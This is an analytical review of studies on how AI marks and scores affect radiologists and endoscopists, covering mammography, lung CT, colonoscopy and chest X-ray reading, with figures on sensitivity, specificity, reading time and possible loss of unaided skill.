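*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) describes a Swedish experiment in which three radiologists read 758 mammograms that others had already judged in routine screening. The mammograms were made between 2010 and 2013, and half came from women who received a cancer diagnosis within two years. The radiologists read them in pairs without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial program, Insight MMG. The program laid a coloured patch over each suspicious location and gave each breast a score, so it provided both localized evidence and something close to a verdict.

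| | Original screening | Re-read without AI | Re-read with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer recalled or flagged (sensitivity) | 61% | 81% | 75% | 69% |
| Healthy women cleared (specificity) | 98% | 67% | 86% | 96% |
| d′ for cancer (derived) | about 2.4 | about 1.3 | about 1.8 | about 2.2 |
| Mean seconds for both readings | – | 21 | 13 | – |

The first two columns seem to show the prevalence effect. Nobody told the radiologists how many cancers to expect, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed that there were a lot and became more willing to recall women. The original readers also knew about symptoms and past biopsies, which may be why they were so much better at telling cancer from healthy tissue.

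With the AI, the radiologists' sensitivity fell by 6 percentage points (a relative drop of 7 percent) and their specificity rose by 19 points (a relative rise of 28 percent). They became more discerning and more reluctant to recall patients, which moved them towards the program's settings. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without the AI, and found 16 that they had missed without it.

The AI mostly influenced readers towards dismissing suspicions. Individual readers changed a positive reading to a negative one 168 times and a negative to a positive only six times. Of the 168 changes to negative, 111 were right and 57 dismissed cancers. A patch of colour shows a reader where to look, but readers presumably drop a suspicion because of a low score or the lack of a patch. The experiment can't separate the effect of the score from that of the missing patch.

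The drop from 21 to 13 seconds is the largest relative time saving in any of the mammogram experiments, but also one of the least certain. Everyone read the images without AI first, so practice could account for part of the drop. Practice helped the DeepMind fact-checkers considerably, and they came to do as well unaided as with quotes. The recorded time also excluded the time needed to describe the findings after the decision.

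In *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, Kiraly, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem of order by having American and Japanese radiologists read 627 lung scans with and without AI, in random order and a month apart. The software circled up to three regions and wrote a level of suspicion under each. Specificity rose from 57 to 63 percent in the American study and from 23 to 30 percent in the Japanese one, with no significant change in sensitivity. So AI with marks can reduce false alarms without a significant loss of sensitivity, at least when about one scan in five shows a cancer, as here. Because each circle again came with a suspicion level, the results don't separate the effect of the circles from that of the ratings.

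### A trial with 106,000 women

Screening programmes have since tested AI on patients at the true rate of disease. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening found 80.5 percent of the cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it (p = 0.031). Specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups.

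The other cancers were found between screenings, at a rate of 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without. If radiologists using AI had started to overlook many unmarked cancers, the rate with AI should have been higher, but it was lower. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so a modest increase remains possible.

The radiologists also did 44 percent fewer readings with AI. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, an earlier report on the same trial, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) count 61,248 readings with AI and 109,692 without. The number fell because fewer people read each image, so it doesn't show whether a mark makes any one reading faster.

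The extra cancers can't be attributed to the marks, because the software did several things at once. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure. The program scored every mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists saw the score from the start. Marks were available only for scores of 8 to 10, about 30 percent of the images, and radiologists turned them on only after reading the image without them. Radiologists were also instructed to recall women in the top 1 percent of scores unless the finding was obviously false. About 530 women were in that top 1 percent, and the AI-supported group had 1,110 recalls in all.

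The sorting could have raised detection by itself. In earlier studies, 87 to 90 percent of the cancers that screening found had a score of 10. If the same held in the trial, about one woman in 18 on the high-risk list had a cancer that screening could find, compared with fewer than one in a thousand on the other list. Cancers were then much less rare on the high-risk list, and because of the prevalence effect, radiologists reading that list should miss fewer of them. Another trial shows that AI can help without showing the reader any marks. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study by Dembrower and others in which radiologists read without seeing the AI's results, and the AI could send a case to a joint discussion on its own. This also did better than ordinary double reading.

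The Swedish trial could not isolate the effect of the marks because it had no third group whose images were sorted and scored in the same way but never marked. It does support having the reader search first and then turn the marks on. Tufano and colleagues recommended the same order for code review.

### Marks on live video

Colonoscopy gives a more direct comparison, because the software doesn't decide who reads what. A doctor moves a camera through the bowel looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while the software flags suspicious spots. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews two randomized trials. In the trial by Repici and others, with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8 percent of patients with the software and 40.4 percent without it. In the trial by Wang and others, with 1,058 patients, the rates were 29.1 and 20.3 percent. The gain in the first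 trial was mostly in adenomas smaller than 10 millimetres.

This is probably the best field evidence that marks help people find things, but it has limits as evidence about checking. Adenomas are common, so these doctors were not looking for something rare. A doctor who knows the software is running may also move the camera differently, and the software can only flag what the camera shows. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients went on to develop cancer.

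A larger gap in both the mammography and colonoscopy trials is that they count cancers and adenomas but don't report how often doctors overruled a wrong mark or missed something the AI hadn't marked. A hospital can use these trials to judge whether the software is likely to help its patients, but not how well its doctors will catch the AI's errors.

Using AI may also erode people's unaided skill. A 2025 study by Budzyń and others, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, examined colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of them before their clinics adopted AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards. If the AI caused this, the doctors lost about a fifth of their unaided detection rate. But the study compared two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups, so a change in patients or workload could have produced the same fall. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the result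 as a signal that needs confirming. By contrast, Goh's luggage screeners searched better unaided after practising with marks, though over hours rather than months.

If the fall is real and the gains in the two trials also hold, a clinic would find more adenomas overall only if it used the software in more than about 30 to 40 percent of its procedures. Using it occasionally would be worse than using it routinely or not at all.

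### Seconds per image

Marks save much less time in routine work than in some experiments. Shin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, timed 11 radiologists at a Korean hospital over four months of ordinary work. The system showed AI results, with outlines around suspected lesions, for two months and hid them for the other two. Across 18,680 chest X-rays, the mean reading time was 13.3 seconds with AI and 14.8 without, a difference of two and a half minutes per 100 X-rays.

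Even this saving may be partly due to differences in which X-rays people read. The AI rated 37.4 percent of the X-rays as abnormal in the months with AI and 44.5 percent in the months without. Shin and colleagues suspect that radiologists used the AI scores on their worklists to pick easier images. If the mix of normal and abnormal X-rays had been the same in both periods, the saving would shrink only to about 1.3 seconds, but that adjustment can't account for easier images within each category.

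In other studies, reading time with AI fell, rose or stayed about the same. Shin and colleagues cite an experiment with 228 chest X-rays in which reading time fell from 24 to 12 seconds, and a study of health check-ups in which the median rose from 14 to 19 seconds. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a reader study of mammograms in which sensitivity rose from 83 to 86 percent with AI and reading took about two and a half minutes with or without it.

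In the Korean study, AI saved radiologists time only on X-rays where it reported nothing, which took them 10.8 seconds with AI and 13.1 without. X-rays where it outlined something took 18.6 seconds with AI and 18.4 without. The outlines gave radiologists something to assess and describe. A lesion the AI missed would be on the X-rays without outlines, and Shin and colleagues did not measure how many of these lesions the radiologists found.
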